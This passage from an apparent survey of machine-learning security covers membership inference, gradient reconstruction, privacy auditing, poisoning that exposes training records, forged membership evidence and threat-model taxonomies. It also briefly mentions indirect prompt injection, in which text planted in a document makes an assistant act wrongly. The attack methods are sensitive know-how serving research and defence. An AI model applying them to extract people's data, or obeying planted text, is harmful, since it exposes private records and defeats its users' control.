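The division also works on a network whose first layer connects every input to every unit, if the update comes from one record. When it fails, because the update mixes many records or the network has another design, the attacker can search for a record $x'$ whose gradient matches the one received:

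$$\min_{x'} \; \|g(x') - g\|_2^2$$

Here $g$ is the observed gradient and $g(x')$ is the gradient the attacker computes for a guess $x'$. The attacker adjusts the guess step by step, as in a search for an adversarial example, and needs no further queries. Larger batches and more training steps between updates make the search harder, because many combinations of records then fit the same update. Devices can also clip their updates and add noise before sending them, as in DP-SGD.

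The attacker can now be the server, which can reconstruct data while following the protocol exactly, or another participant, who sees each new version of the model. A threat model that covers only queries to the finished model leaves out both.

### Measuring $\varepsilon$ with an attack

A membership test can also help a developer check a privacy claim. Differential privacy limits every attack to TPR ≤ $e^{\varepsilon}$ FPR + $\delta$. Turned around, the success of any one attack sets a minimum for $\varepsilon$:

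$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

LiRA identified 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 classifier's training examples at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If $\delta$ is negligible, this means training had an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\ln 84$, or about 4.4. The true value is much larger because the classifier had no privacy protection. If its developer had claimed $\varepsilon = 1$, the test would have disproved the claim, and the cause might have been a programming error. The proof behind DP-SGD gives an upper bound on $\varepsilon$, and an audit gives a lower bound. A small lower bound doesn't prove privacy, since the attack may have been weak.

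The auditor has to estimate the two rates, which takes a lot of computation. In the direct approach, the auditor makes up an unusual record, called a canary, trains many models with it and many without it, and attacks each one. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 of each and the attack is right every time. At 95% confidence, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.37% and the true-positive rate as low as 99.63%, so the auditor can claim only that $\varepsilon$ is at least 5.6.

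Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski showed in *Privacy auditing with one (1) training run* (2023) how to avoid the repetition. The auditor makes up many canaries, flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it, trains one model, and then guesses the coin flips. Before seeing the model, the odds for each canary are even. Differential privacy with $\delta = 0$ lets the model shift those odds by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, even for an auditor who knows all the other flips. Each guess is therefore right with a probability of at most

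$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

which is 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$. If the auditor gets 900 of 1,000 guesses right, the true probability is at least about 88% at 95% confidence, so $\varepsilon$ is at least about 2.0. The auditor may also skip uncertain cases. Guessing only 100 of the canaries and getting all of them right gives a minimum of about 3.5, which is the same reason that LiRA's few confident accusations matter more than its average accuracy.

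Both approaches avoid the base-rate and data problems of real attacks, because the auditor decides which records go in and knows the answer.

### Checking whether data is gone

Membership tests can similarly help check whether a developer has removed a person's data from a model on request. Retraining without the data is safe but expensive, so developers look for ways to remove its influence from the existing model. The record in the LiRA example scores 4 on average in models that trained on it and 1 in models that did not. If it scores 3.8 after the supposed deletion, the deletion probably failed. A score of 1.2 would be consistent with successful deletion.

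The easy record's averages, 6 and 5.8, are too close for any score to settle the question. A developer could also adjust the model to score low on this test while other traces of the record remained. Passing a deletion test is therefore weaker evidence than failing one.

A failed deletion test can also mislead. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that standard membership tests confuse a record's presence in the training data with the presence of similar content. If a developer deletes one copy of a news report at someone's request but leaves twenty lightly edited copies from other sites in the training set, the membership score will stay high even though the developer did what the person asked. Whether that counts as deletion depends on what the person wanted, and they may have wanted the model to forget the information, not just one file.

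### Why a membership score does not prove training use

Authors and publishers who suspect that a developer trained a model on their work want to run the same tests from outside. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that such outside tests cannot produce convincing evidence.

The accuser has to show that the model's behavior would be very unlikely if the developer had not used the work. That is a claim about the false-positive rate over models trained without it. A researcher can measure that rate by training such models. An outsider does not know the rest of the training data or the training procedure, and could not afford to repeat the training anyway. Zhang's group examine three substitutes and reject each:

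- **Using texts published after the model's training as non-members.** These differ from the work in topic and date, which is the flaw that Das and colleagues had found in the test sets. Nor do they show how models trained without this particular work would treat it. Suppose such models give it a low loss half the time by chance, and give every other unseen text a high loss. The accuser would measure a false-positive rate of zero when the true rate is 50%.
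- **Using texts from just before and just after the cutoff date.** This reduces the difference in topics, but it only works for works published around that date. The developer may also have collected that source much earlier, or added newer data later without saying so.
- **Using unpublished alternatives, such as earlier drafts.** Publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still find "Harry Potter" far more familiar, because of reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia.

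Rezaei and Liu (2022) had made a narrower version of the objection in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, which imagines an investigator presenting a membership test to a judge. They found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member, so the accused company could discredit the investigator by showing the judge such false positives.

### Evidence that would hold up

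Zhang's group think that an owner who prepares in advance can do better. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article, hidden in the page's code. Later it computes the model's loss on all billion possible numbers and checks where the real one ranks. If the developer never used the article, the model has no connection to the draw, and every rank is equally likely. For a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible numbers, the chance that the real one lands in the lowest $k$ by luck is at most

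$$\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

A rank in the lowest 1,000 would occur by chance at most once in a million times. This argument requires no assumption about how the developer trained the model, but it only works if nobody quotes the number elsewhere. A developer who strips out hidden text will also remove the evidence.

A watermark spreads the same kind of random signal through the wording. The owner uses a secret key to favor certain words, then tests whether the model's output favors them too. Zhang's group cite work that detects watermarks with high confidence when 5% of the training text carries them, which is far more than one author could supply to a web-scale dataset. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports a detection rate of 73.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%, for a 7-billion-parameter model and an injection rate of 10%. The paper notes that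 the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate, 73.4, is well above 10, which forensic statisticians often call strong evidence. But if the prior probability that the developer used the data is 1%, a positive result would raise it to only about 43%.

Neither method helps with work that is already public, so Zhang's group recommend extraction for it. If a model reproduces a long, unusual passage from a short prompt, chance is not a plausible explanation. They estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. Even if each of 50 tokens had only two plausible choices, the probability that 1,000 prompts would produce a given passage by chance is about one in a trillion. This estimate simplifies by treating all plausible outputs as equally likely, but the margin is very large. Ahmed and colleagues use the same reasoning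 to claim that their 100-word passages were in the training data, but they don't make that claim for the rest of each book.

Some researchers still hope to make membership tests rigorous. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that selects a set of likely members and provably limits the share of non-members in it. Such guarantees usually depend on comparison records that are known non-members and otherwise resemble the candidates, and Zhang objects that an outsider cannot get such records. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) raises another problem, which better statistics would not solve. It models a judge, a prosecutor and an accused developer who may have paraphrased the texts before training. Paraphrasing preserved the texts' meaning and their value as training data but made the tests' signals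 unstable.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes internal audits from outside accusations. A model owner who audits a model before release plays both sides of the membership game, while an outside accuser faces an owner with a reason to dispute the result. The objections from Zhang's group apply to outside accusations but not to internal audits.

### In court

Lawsuits have mostly relied on extraction. In 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and submitted 100 articles that it alleged GPT-4 had memorized. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) reports that by May 2024 OpenAI's models no longer reproduced them exactly, probably because OpenAI had trained them further or filtered their output. The paper then tested whether the models could guess surprising words in the articles, and found that this worked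 better on GPT-4 than asking for the text. Its comparison articles came from CNN and were published after the models were trained, so the test has the flaws that Zhang's group describe. The case also shows that evidence from a commercial model can disappear, and that a failed extraction is weak evidence about what the developer trained on.

Ahmed and colleagues summarize the rulings up to January 2026. In *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, two US courts found that training a language model on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits. Both noted that the authors had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books. A German court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a music-rights society, holding that both text extracted from a model and text memorized inside it can be infringing copies. OpenAI's appeal was still pending.

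In cases like these, the parties often dispute what the model kept more than whether the work was used in training. A membership score is evidence only about use in training, and a court that needs to settle that question may be able to order the developer to disclose the training data. The effort needed to extract the text may also matter. Simple prompts were enough in the GEMA case, while Ahmed's group needed thousands of altered requests to get one chapter out of GPT-4.1.

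## Attacks that combine the two

Research on adversarial examples has mostly ignored the privacy of the training data, and research on membership inference has mostly assumed that the records an attacker tests are genuine and the training data are clean. Experiments since 2019 have dropped these restrictions. In some, a defence against one attack makes the other easier. In others, attackers use adversarial search or poisoning to find members, or to make non-members look like members.

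### The privacy cost of robust training

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested whether training a model to resist adversarial examples also makes its training images easier to identify. Of the six defences they covered, three were forms of adversarial training, including Madry's, and the other three train a network so that the developer can prove it resists perturbations up to a set size.

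Their attacker already has the record and its correct label $y$. The attacker searches for an adversarial example $x_{adv}$ close to the record, within the budget the developer used in training, and answers "member" if the model is still confident in the correct label:

$$F(x_{adv})_y \ge \tau$$

Here $F(x_{adv})_y$ is the model's confidence in $y$, and $\tau$ is a threshold. The table compares two CIFAR-10 classifiers, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel.

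| | Ordinary training | Madry's adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training photos | 100% | 99.99% |
| Accuracy on new photos | 95.01% | 87.25% |
| Accuracy on altered training photos | 0% | 96.08% |
| Accuracy on altered new photos | 0% | 46.61% |
| Accuracy of the best membership attack | 57.43% | 75.67% |

The network is robust mostly on the photos it trained on. An attacker who alters a photo and answers "member" whenever the network's label does not change would be right 74.7% of the time, if half the candidates are members. That rule accounts for almost all of the leak. The attack also works without altering the photo. A threshold on the network's confidence in the original photo was right 74.89% of the time, so any customer who sees confidence scores can exploit the leak.

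Other tests by Song and colleagues support this explanation. The attack's accuracy was 66.5% with a training budget of 2/255, 72.4% with 4/255 and 75.7% with 8/255, so the more robust networks leaked more. The attack's accuracy also rose with the share of training photos used for robust training. When the group retrained both kinds of network without certain photos, the robust network's confidence in those photos changed more, so each photo had more influence on it.

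The largest increase came from a defence with provable robustness. On a set of face photos of 38 people, the attack was right 55.9% of the time against an ordinary network and 76.1% against the certified one. Its advantage over guessing rose about 4.5-fold, from 11.7% to 52.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the certified networks leaked less than the ordinary one because they fitted their training data poorly, getting only 75% to 90% of it right, which left little for an attacker to detect. On a fifth of CIFAR-10, which a certified network could fit, the attack's accuracy rose from 71.5% for the ordinary network to as much as 78.5% for a certified one.

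Song's group leave open whether robustness must reduce privacy, but one of their results suggests that it need not. They added a penalty to adversarial training that makes the network treat altered and unaltered images alike. On Fashion-MNIST, this cut the attack's accuracy from 64.5% to 51.5% and raised the network's accuracy on altered new images from 68.1% to 78.7%, though its accuracy on unaltered images fell by 3.9 points. On the face photos, the attack was still right 63.1% of the time, well above its accuracy against the ordinary network.

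These are all average accuracies, measured with members making up half the candidates and the threshold set at its best possible value. They show that robust training increases leakage, but not how many members an attacker could identify with very few false positives.

### Using the decision boundary to find members

An attacker who sees only a model's predicted labels can guess that every correctly classified record is a member of the training set, but the gap between training and test accuracy limits how well this works. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) improves on this by using the labels to measure how far a record lies from the decision boundary, because training tends to leave members farther from it than non-members.

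For a linear classifier with two classes, this distance carries the same information as the confidence score $p$:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\|w\|_2} = \frac{1}{\|w\|_2}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is the constant term and $\|w\|_2$ is the length of $w$. In the toy spam filter, the weights are 2 and −1.5, so $\|w\|_2$ is 2.5. A message with "free" twice has a score of $z = 3$ and lies 1.2 from the boundary, while a message with "free" once has $z = 1$ and lies 0.4 from it. An attacker who can measure these distances can rank the messages exactly as their confidence scores would.

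Neural networks are not linear, but the group expected the relationship to hold approximately. Their attack runs as follows:

1. Query the model with the record. If the label is wrong, set the distance to zero.
2. Otherwise, use HopSkipJump, the label-only search for adversarial examples, to find the closest input that gets a different label.
3. Measure the overall length of the change.
4. Answer "member" if the length is above a threshold chosen with a shadow model.

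The attack uses the adversarial example only to measure a distance, so it doesn't need to fool anyone. On CIFAR-10 networks with 100 to 10,000 training photos, it was at least as accurate as an attack that used the full list of confidence scores. For data other than images, the attack replaced the search with random changes to the record and counted how often the label stayed the same. With 10,000 queries, this version came within four percentage points of the score-based attacks.

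A version that needs fewer queries rotates or shifts a photo slightly and checks whether the label stays correct. It beat every other attack the group tried on networks trained with the same kind of data augmentation, and augmentation sometimes increased the leak. Rahmani and colleagues found the opposite when they used LiRA to attack networks trained with augmentation. The two groups used different networks and measures, but their disagreement is another reason not to treat a low LiRA result as proof that augmentation protects members.

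Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, independently developed a similar boundary attack and also found that members lie farther from the decision boundary. Some of their attacks did better than earlier ones that used scores.

These attacks have limits. Choquette-Choo's group used the small, overfitted models of earlier studies to show that labels are enough wherever scores are. The distance to the decision boundary is also hard to measure reliably. According to *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023), HopSkipJump starts from a random image, so the same record can be classified as a member in one run and a non-member in another, and the usual version missed the shortest distance for more than half of the records. The paper's own attack first searches towards every wrong class, then continues with the closest. *OSLO* (2024)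 reports that existing label-only attacks typically need many queries and struggle to find many members at low false-positive rates. Removing the scores therefore makes membership inference require more queries and become less certain, but doesn't prevent it.

### MemGuard

Some defenders kept the scores but disguised them. Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, started from the fact that the membership attacker often uses a classifier trained on confidence scores. Like other classifiers, it has adversarial examples, so the service can alter its scores to mislead it:

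1. The defender trains a membership classifier of their own. They do not know which one the attacker uses, so they rely on transfer.
2. For each query, the defender looks for a small change to the scores that leaves this classifier guessing at random. The top label must stay the same, and the scores must still form a valid probability distribution.
3. The service adds the change with a certain probability, chosen to keep the average distortion within a set budget.

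Suppose a model returns 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 for three classes, and the defender finds that 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12 would confuse the membership classifier. The absolute changes add up to 0.40. If the average distortion can be at most 0.10, the service can return the altered scores a quarter of the time.

MemGuard needs no retraining and never changes a predicted label, which matters in medicine or finance, where even a 1% loss of accuracy may be unacceptable. In tests on three datasets, it reduced the accuracy of membership attacks more than rival defences that distorted the confidence scores by the same amount. Jia and colleagues also considered an attacker who adapts by adversarially training the membership classifier, but this attacker still relies on the scores.

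An attacker can ignore the scores and use only the labels, which MemGuard leaves intact. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested MemGuard on CIFAR-10, their label-only attacks worked almost as well as they did without it. They call this kind of defence confidence masking, after gradient masking, because both hide the signal that known attacks use without moving the decision boundary. Their attacks also broke adversarial regularization, a defence that trains a network to resist a membership classifier.

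The attack stayed within MemGuard's threat model, because anyone who receives confidence scores can also see which label scores highest. MemGuard's designers had assumed black-box access but tested only attackers who used it in one way. Choquette-Choo's group found that only differential privacy and strong weight regularization meaningfully reduced leakage, including for unusual records.

### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

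Huang and colleagues warned in 2011 that an attacker who controls some training examples might make a system reveal others. Two groups tested this idea on modern models in 2022. In *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who wants to learn which records of one class were used in training. The attacker can add records to the training set and has similar data of their own, but does not know the victim's other records.

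In the simpler version, the attacker adds images of the target class to the training set with random wrong labels. If half the airplanes have labels such as "cat" or "ship", the network cannot fit its data by learning what airplanes look like, so it has to memorize details of individual images, including the correctly labeled ones that belong to other people.

Chen and colleagues added 1,000 mislabeled airplanes to the 10,000 clean training images of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The AUC of a simple membership attack on the airplane class rose from 0.69 to 0.93. The poison equaled only 10% of the clean data overall, but because the classes were equally large, it contained about as many mislabeled airplanes as there were clean ones.

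A developer might notice so many wrong labels, so the group also designed a clean-label version. It applies when the victim builds a classifier on a public pretrained network that the attacker also has. As in *Poison Frogs*, the attacker slightly alters a correctly labeled image of another class until the network represents it almost like an image of the target class. The altered image then affects the part of the classifier that the victim trains as a mislabeled example of the target class would, so it exposes members as the wrong labels do.

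The group reports that both versions made membership inference more precise and had little effect on the model's overall accuracy, so a routine accuracy test might not reveal them. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) investigated how poisoning could increase leakage through membership inference, the inference of a record's missing attributes and the extraction of text from language models.

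Poisoning matters most when several parties contribute data or a developer collects data from the web. A defender who treats poisoning only as a risk to accuracy would accept harmless-looking records from a contributor, and a privacy test on the clean data alone would underestimate how much the model leaks. The attacker has to poison the data before training and query the model afterwards, so a defender who considers each stage separately can miss the connection.

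### Forged members

Membership tests also serve as evidence in audits and copyright disputes, where the person who supplies the record may want a particular answer. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, showed how to make a photo that a model never trained on look like a member. The forger runs the usual adversarial search in reverse. Instead of lowering the model's confidence in the correct label, they raise it as far as the budget allows:

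$$\max_{x'} \; p_y(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $p_y$ is the model's confidence in the correct label. The forged photo looks like the original, and the model classifies it correctly. Most membership tests treat high confidence as a sign of membership, so a photo made to fool one of them often fools others.

The table shows the probability that a membership test scores a non-member above a true member. A perfect test gives 0%, and guessing gives 50%. The forger could change each pixel by at most 4/255.

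| Photos | Loss attack, unaltered | Loss attack, forged | LiRA, unaltered | LiRA, forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37% | 95% | 28% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 61% | 4% | 34% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 44% | 96% | 39% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 mixed with ImageNet photos (CINIC-10) | 27% | 93% | 15% | 50% |

The loss attack ranked most forged photos above genuine members in every collection. LiRA performed much better on CIFAR-10, but it could not distinguish forged photos from members on CINIC-10.

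Gao and colleagues also found a way to detect forgeries. The search for a forgery tends to end where the model's loss is almost flat, so the gradient with respect to the input is unusually small. Among photos with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, the gradient's average length was 1.09 for true members and 0.73 for forged ones. A detector based on this difference had an AUC of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 when the auditor had the model's weights, and about 0.82 when the auditor estimated the gradient from confidence scores.

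A forger who knows about the detector can try to keep the gradient large. This reduced the detector's AUC to 0.59, but the forgeries then hardly worked. LiRA ranked them above true members 28.8% of the time, compared with 28.1% for unaltered photos. The group concludes that forgers face an unavoidable trade-off between evading detection and fooling the attack. That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because the group ran it with LiRA on CIFAR-10, where even an unrestricted forger gained only seven points. Against the loss attack, a forger gains 58 points and could still benefit after giving up many of them to avoid detection.

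Forgery adds a problem to disputes over training data. Zhang's group objected that an outside accuser cannot measure how often a membership test is wrong by chance. An accuser who alters the photos can deliberately make the test wrong, then blame a developer who never used them. Someone could also upload altered photos to a shared collection so that an auditor wrongly concludes that a competitor trained on them.

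Gao's group tested the attack only on images and gave the forger the model's weights, although they expect existing black-box methods to work as well. The forger must alter the photo before the auditor receives it, so an auditor can avoid the problem by getting the original from an independent source. The auditor could also insist on an archived copy older than the model, since the forger needs a model to work from. Internal audits with canaries are much less exposed, because no outsider supplies the records.

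## How published threat models were rewritten

The Berkeley taxonomies of 2006 to 2011 came before shadow models and before anyone had fooled a deep image classifier. From 2016 on, survey writers, standards bodies and lawmakers added membership inference and adversarial examples to their lists of what can go wrong with a learned model.

### Two versions of one survey

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) sorted the known attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals and capabilities in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security). They wrote only that their threat model expanded on earlier ones, such as the Berkeley group's. In the 2018 version, they added that it also draws on "recent developments like adversarial examples and membership inference attacks".

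This is direct testimony that the two attacks influenced a published threat model, but it doesn't show how much they changed it. The 2016 version already had most of the structure and cited both attacks, although Shokri's paper on membership inference was only weeks old. Privacy was not a new goal either, since Huang and colleagues had treated leaks of training data as a violation in 2011. The main addition in 2018 was an account of who trusts whom. The revision also dropped a theorem about the tension between a model's accuracy and its resistance to attack.

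### The pipeline and the people around it

Papernot's group wrote that earlier threat models had looked at learning algorithms in isolation. Theirs covers the whole path from the physical world to the model and back. They illustrate it with a car that reads road signs and a detector of network attacks:

| Stage | Car | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens in the world | A traffic sign comes into view | An attacker sends network traffic |
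| A sensor records it | Camera image | Log of the traffic |
| Software prepares the input | Grid of numbers between 0 and 1 | Packet headers and flow statistics |
| The model computes an output | Probability of each sign | Probability of an attack |
| The system acts | The car brakes | The network shuts down part of itself |

An attacker can interfere at any stage. They can put stickers on a road sign, corrupt the model, or change the model's output before it reaches a car's brakes. They can also tamper with the training data as it is collected, especially if the model keeps learning from data gathered in use. Most pixel attacks change the input just before the model computes its output, so a defence against them protects only one of these stages.

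The 2018 version then asks who has access to these points. It distinguishes four kinds of actor, using a face-recognition login as the example:

| Actor | In the face-recognition example |
|---|---|
| Data owner | The company that installs the login system |
| System provider | The vendor that built it |
| Consumer | The employees who log in with it |
| Outsider | Anyone else who can reach the system or influence its inputs |

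A threat model has to state whether each actor is trusted fully, partly or not at all. The same attack can look quite different depending on these assumptions. A vendor that doesn't trust its customers has to keep the model's parameters secret, while customers who don't trust the vendor have to keep their data from it.

The list fits adversarial examples better than membership inference. Membership inference threatens people whose records are in the training data, such as former patients. They may never have used the system and may not own or control the dataset, so none of the four roles clearly describes them.

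### Privacy as a fourth goal

Computer security traditionally has three goals, which are integrity, availability and confidentiality, or keeping secrets. Both versions of the survey add privacy.

Papernot and colleagues pair integrity with availability, and confidentiality with privacy. Attacks on integrity and availability both act on the model's outputs and often use the same methods. Attacks on confidentiality and privacy both extract information, and whether an attack violates confidentiality or privacy depends on who trusts whom. Stealing a bank's trading model violates confidentiality, while learning from a medical model that a certain patient was in its training data violates privacy. The survey lists membership tests, filling in the missing part of a partly known record, and extracting training data as attacks on privacy.

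### The grid of attacks

The survey's most useful contribution is a grid of attacks on trained models, with rows for what the attacker sees and columns for what they want. The table below rebuilds the 2018 grid with one example in each filled cell. Cells with no attack in 2018 are marked "Empty", followed by an attack that later fit.

| What the attacker sees | Any wrong output | A chosen wrong output | Membership | Training data | A copy of the model |
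|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box, direct input | Fast gradient sign method | Szegedy's attack | Test on image generators | Property inference | Empty: attacker already has the model |
| White box, through the pipeline | Printed photos | Spectacle frames | Empty | Empty | Empty: attacker already has the model |
| Black box with scores | Genetic search against malware detectors | Empty, then gradients estimated from scores | Shadow models | Model inversion | Solving equations |
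| Black box without scores, with similar data | Transfer | Transfer | Empty, then distance to the boundary | Empty, then books continued from their opening | Solving equations |
| Black box without scores or data | Substitute model | Attack on several networks at once | Empty, then the correct-label rule | Empty, then ChatGPT repeating one word | Empty, then near-copies from labels |
| Black box, through the pipeline | Printed photos | Empty, then text planted for an assistant | Empty | Empty | Empty |

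In the 2018 grid, ten of the 12 integrity cells, which cover wrong outputs, contained an attack, compared with six of the 18 cells for membership, training data and model copies. Only three cells had been filled since 2016. Two held newer papers, one on membership tests against image-generating networks and one on Liu and Chen's attack on several networks. The third held Szegedy's 2013 paper, which the group had previously listed only in other cells.

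Some of the later entries fit the grid only loosely. It was designed mainly for classifiers, and a chatbot's text reply carries more information than a label. The attackers who recovered books had the opening of each book, which is part of the training data. Someone who plants text in an email for an assistant to read acts through the pipeline, like someone who puts stickers on a road sign. The correct-label rule, which flags a record as a member whenever the model classifies it correctly, was already online in 2017, but the survey did not list it.

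Most of the later entries are in rows where the attacker sees no scores, so an empty cell in 2018 was poor evidence that hiding scores protected anything. Apart from the two cells where the attacker already has the model, the cells still empty are all privacy cells in the pipeline rows. One likely reason is that membership inference works best when the attacker can submit the exact record, and a photo of a printed photo is a different input.

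The grid has no column for availability. It also has no row for an attacker who alters the training data and later queries the model, so it doesn't cover poisoning that exposes other people's records.

### Two problems the survey set aside

Papernot and colleagues left privacy during training out of their threat model. They reasoned that what an attacker learns at that stage depends on the attacker's access to the computers holding the data, which is an ordinary problem of access control. This reasoning fits an intruder trying to read a hospital's files, but it works less well for federated learning, where the server can sometimes reconstruct a training record from a device's update. Access control does not prevent this because the server has permission to receive every update.

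Papernot and his co-authors also called availability "ill defined for a model in isolation", because it concerns people's access to a service and a model is only one part of a service. Their example of an attack is an input that makes a car stop, so that its owner can't use it. Sponge examples, which Papernot helped develop, later gave availability a more direct measure, the time or energy a model needs for one input.

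The objection is still partly valid. The model determines how much work a sponge example can cause, but whether anyone loses access also depends on the hardware and on the limits a service sets.

### An earlier starting date

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates research on attacks against machine learning to 2004 and the work on spam filters by Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek. It disputes the account that the field began in 2014, when Szegedy's results on deep networks became widely known. Biggio and Roli had a stake in the question, because Biggio's own 2013 attack was among the work they thought newer papers had overlooked, but the dates support them. Their history shows how two groups came to find gradient attacks at about the same time. Biggio's group wanted to evade detectors, while Szegedy's wanted to see what networks had learned and expected that changing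 a label would require visible changes to the object or its background.

Biggio and Roli say this difference in purpose led to the misconception that an adversarial example should be as close as possible to the original. A real attacker would use the whole perturbation budget, as in Biggio's 2013 attack. Biggio and Roli recommend testing a model at increasing attack strengths and plotting its accuracy at each one. If one model gets 95% of unaltered inputs right and 20% under a moderate attack, while another gets 92% and 60%, the first would score higher in a test without an attacker even though the second performs better under attack.

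In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their strongest attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, and attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. But the attack was in effect suited to linear models, and gradient attacks later broke detectors of the same kind.

*Wild Patterns* has its own table of attacks, which sorts them by whether the attacker changes test data or training data:

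| The attacker changes | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Evasion, also called adversarial examples | Empty | Model extraction and model inversion |
| Training data | Poisoning that causes chosen errors, including backdoors | Poisoning that causes as many errors as possible | Empty |

Membership inference is missing from the privacy column, though Shokri's paper had been online for a year. Sponge examples, which appeared later, belong in the first empty cell, and the 2022 poisoning attacks that reveal which records were in the training data belong in the second.

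### One label, different attackers

The surveys define "white box" differently. In Papernot's scheme, an attacker who knows only a network's architecture is a white-box attacker, because they have some information about the model. Biggio and Roli reserve "white box" for an attacker who knows everything, including the training data, and call partial knowledge "gray box".

They also doubt that any attack is truly black-box. An attacker targeting an animal classifier knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals. An attacker targeting a malware detector has to know roughly what it measures, because adding code that never runs will not affect a detector that analyzes only how a program behaves. A reported success rate for a "white-box" or "black-box" attack is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also lists what the attacker knew.

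### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the most detailed official vocabulary. The current edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), shares its main title, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, with the 2011 Berkeley paper. It describes each attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

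For predictive systems such as classifiers, the taxonomy lists adversarial examples under evasion, which is an integrity violation. It lists membership inference under privacy compromises and defines it as inferring whether data was in the training set. It follows Biggio and Roli in treating partial knowledge as gray box. Its definition of a white-box attack covers adaptive attacks, so the threat model includes the attacker's knowledge of any defence.

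The taxonomy's part on generative AI lists membership inference under the same name and in the same place, but it omits evasion. Direct and indirect prompt injection fill much of evasion's role. Indirect prompt injection appears under availability, integrity and privacy, because text planted in a document can make an assistant fail, act wrongly or reveal private information. The taxonomy also adds a fourth attacker goal for generative systems, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions a developer has placed on a model.

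NIST reversed one of Papernot's decisions and kept another. It puts model theft under privacy because researchers in the field tend to use the word that way, so confidentiality is no longer a separate goal. It includes energy-latency attacks, which include sponge examples, as availability violations that need only query access. But it also limits its discussion of privacy to deployed models, noting that cryptographic methods can protect data during training and that a model trained this way can still leak information when queried.

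Its history contains a probable slip. It dates early evasion attacks to 1988 and work by Michael Kearns and Ming Li. Papernot and colleagues describe Kearns and Li's analysis as being about an attacker who alters training data, which is poisoning. In that analysis, keeping a classifier's error at or below $\varepsilon$ requires the altered share $\beta$ of the data to satisfy

$$\beta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

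so a classifier with at most 10% error can tolerate an attacker who controls about 9% of the training data. This says nothing about altered inputs to a finished model.

The March 2025 edition was still current in 2026. NIST's publication page lists no successor, only a June 2025 note about an error in the index of attacks.

### A catalogue and two legal texts

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, kept by a US non-profit and organised by the steps an attacker takes. It separates crafting adversarial data from using it to evade a model. It lists membership inference, model inversion and model extraction as ways to get information out through a model's query interface. Unlike the surveys, it includes case studies of particular systems.

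The EU's AI Act (2024) brought adversarial examples into law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoning, "confidentiality attacks", and inputs designed to cause a mistake, which the article calls "adversarial examples or model evasion". The article does not mention membership inference or set a perturbation budget or success rate, so developers still have to decide which attacker to test against.

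In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data can't be assumed to be anonymous. For it to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting people's data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, must be insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The opinion lists membership inference among the attacks developers can test against to support a claim of anonymity.

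| Text | Adversarial examples | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, 2018 | Misprediction, under integrity | Membership test, under privacy |
| Biggio and Roli, 2017 | Evasion, under integrity | Not in the table of attacks |
| NIST, 2025 | Evasion, under integrity, for predictive AI | Privacy compromise, for both kinds of AI |
| MITRE ATLAS | Crafting adversarial data and evading a model | A way to extract information through queries |
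| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Named, with model evasion | Not named, but "confidentiality attacks" could cover it |
| EDPB Opinion 28/2024 | Outside its subject | Named as a test of anonymity |

Article 15 requires the developer to build resistance into the system. Under the opinion, the result of a membership test can affect whether data-protection law applies to the model. How the developer ran the test therefore matters, because a weak attack would make a leaky model look anonymous.

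### What real attackers do

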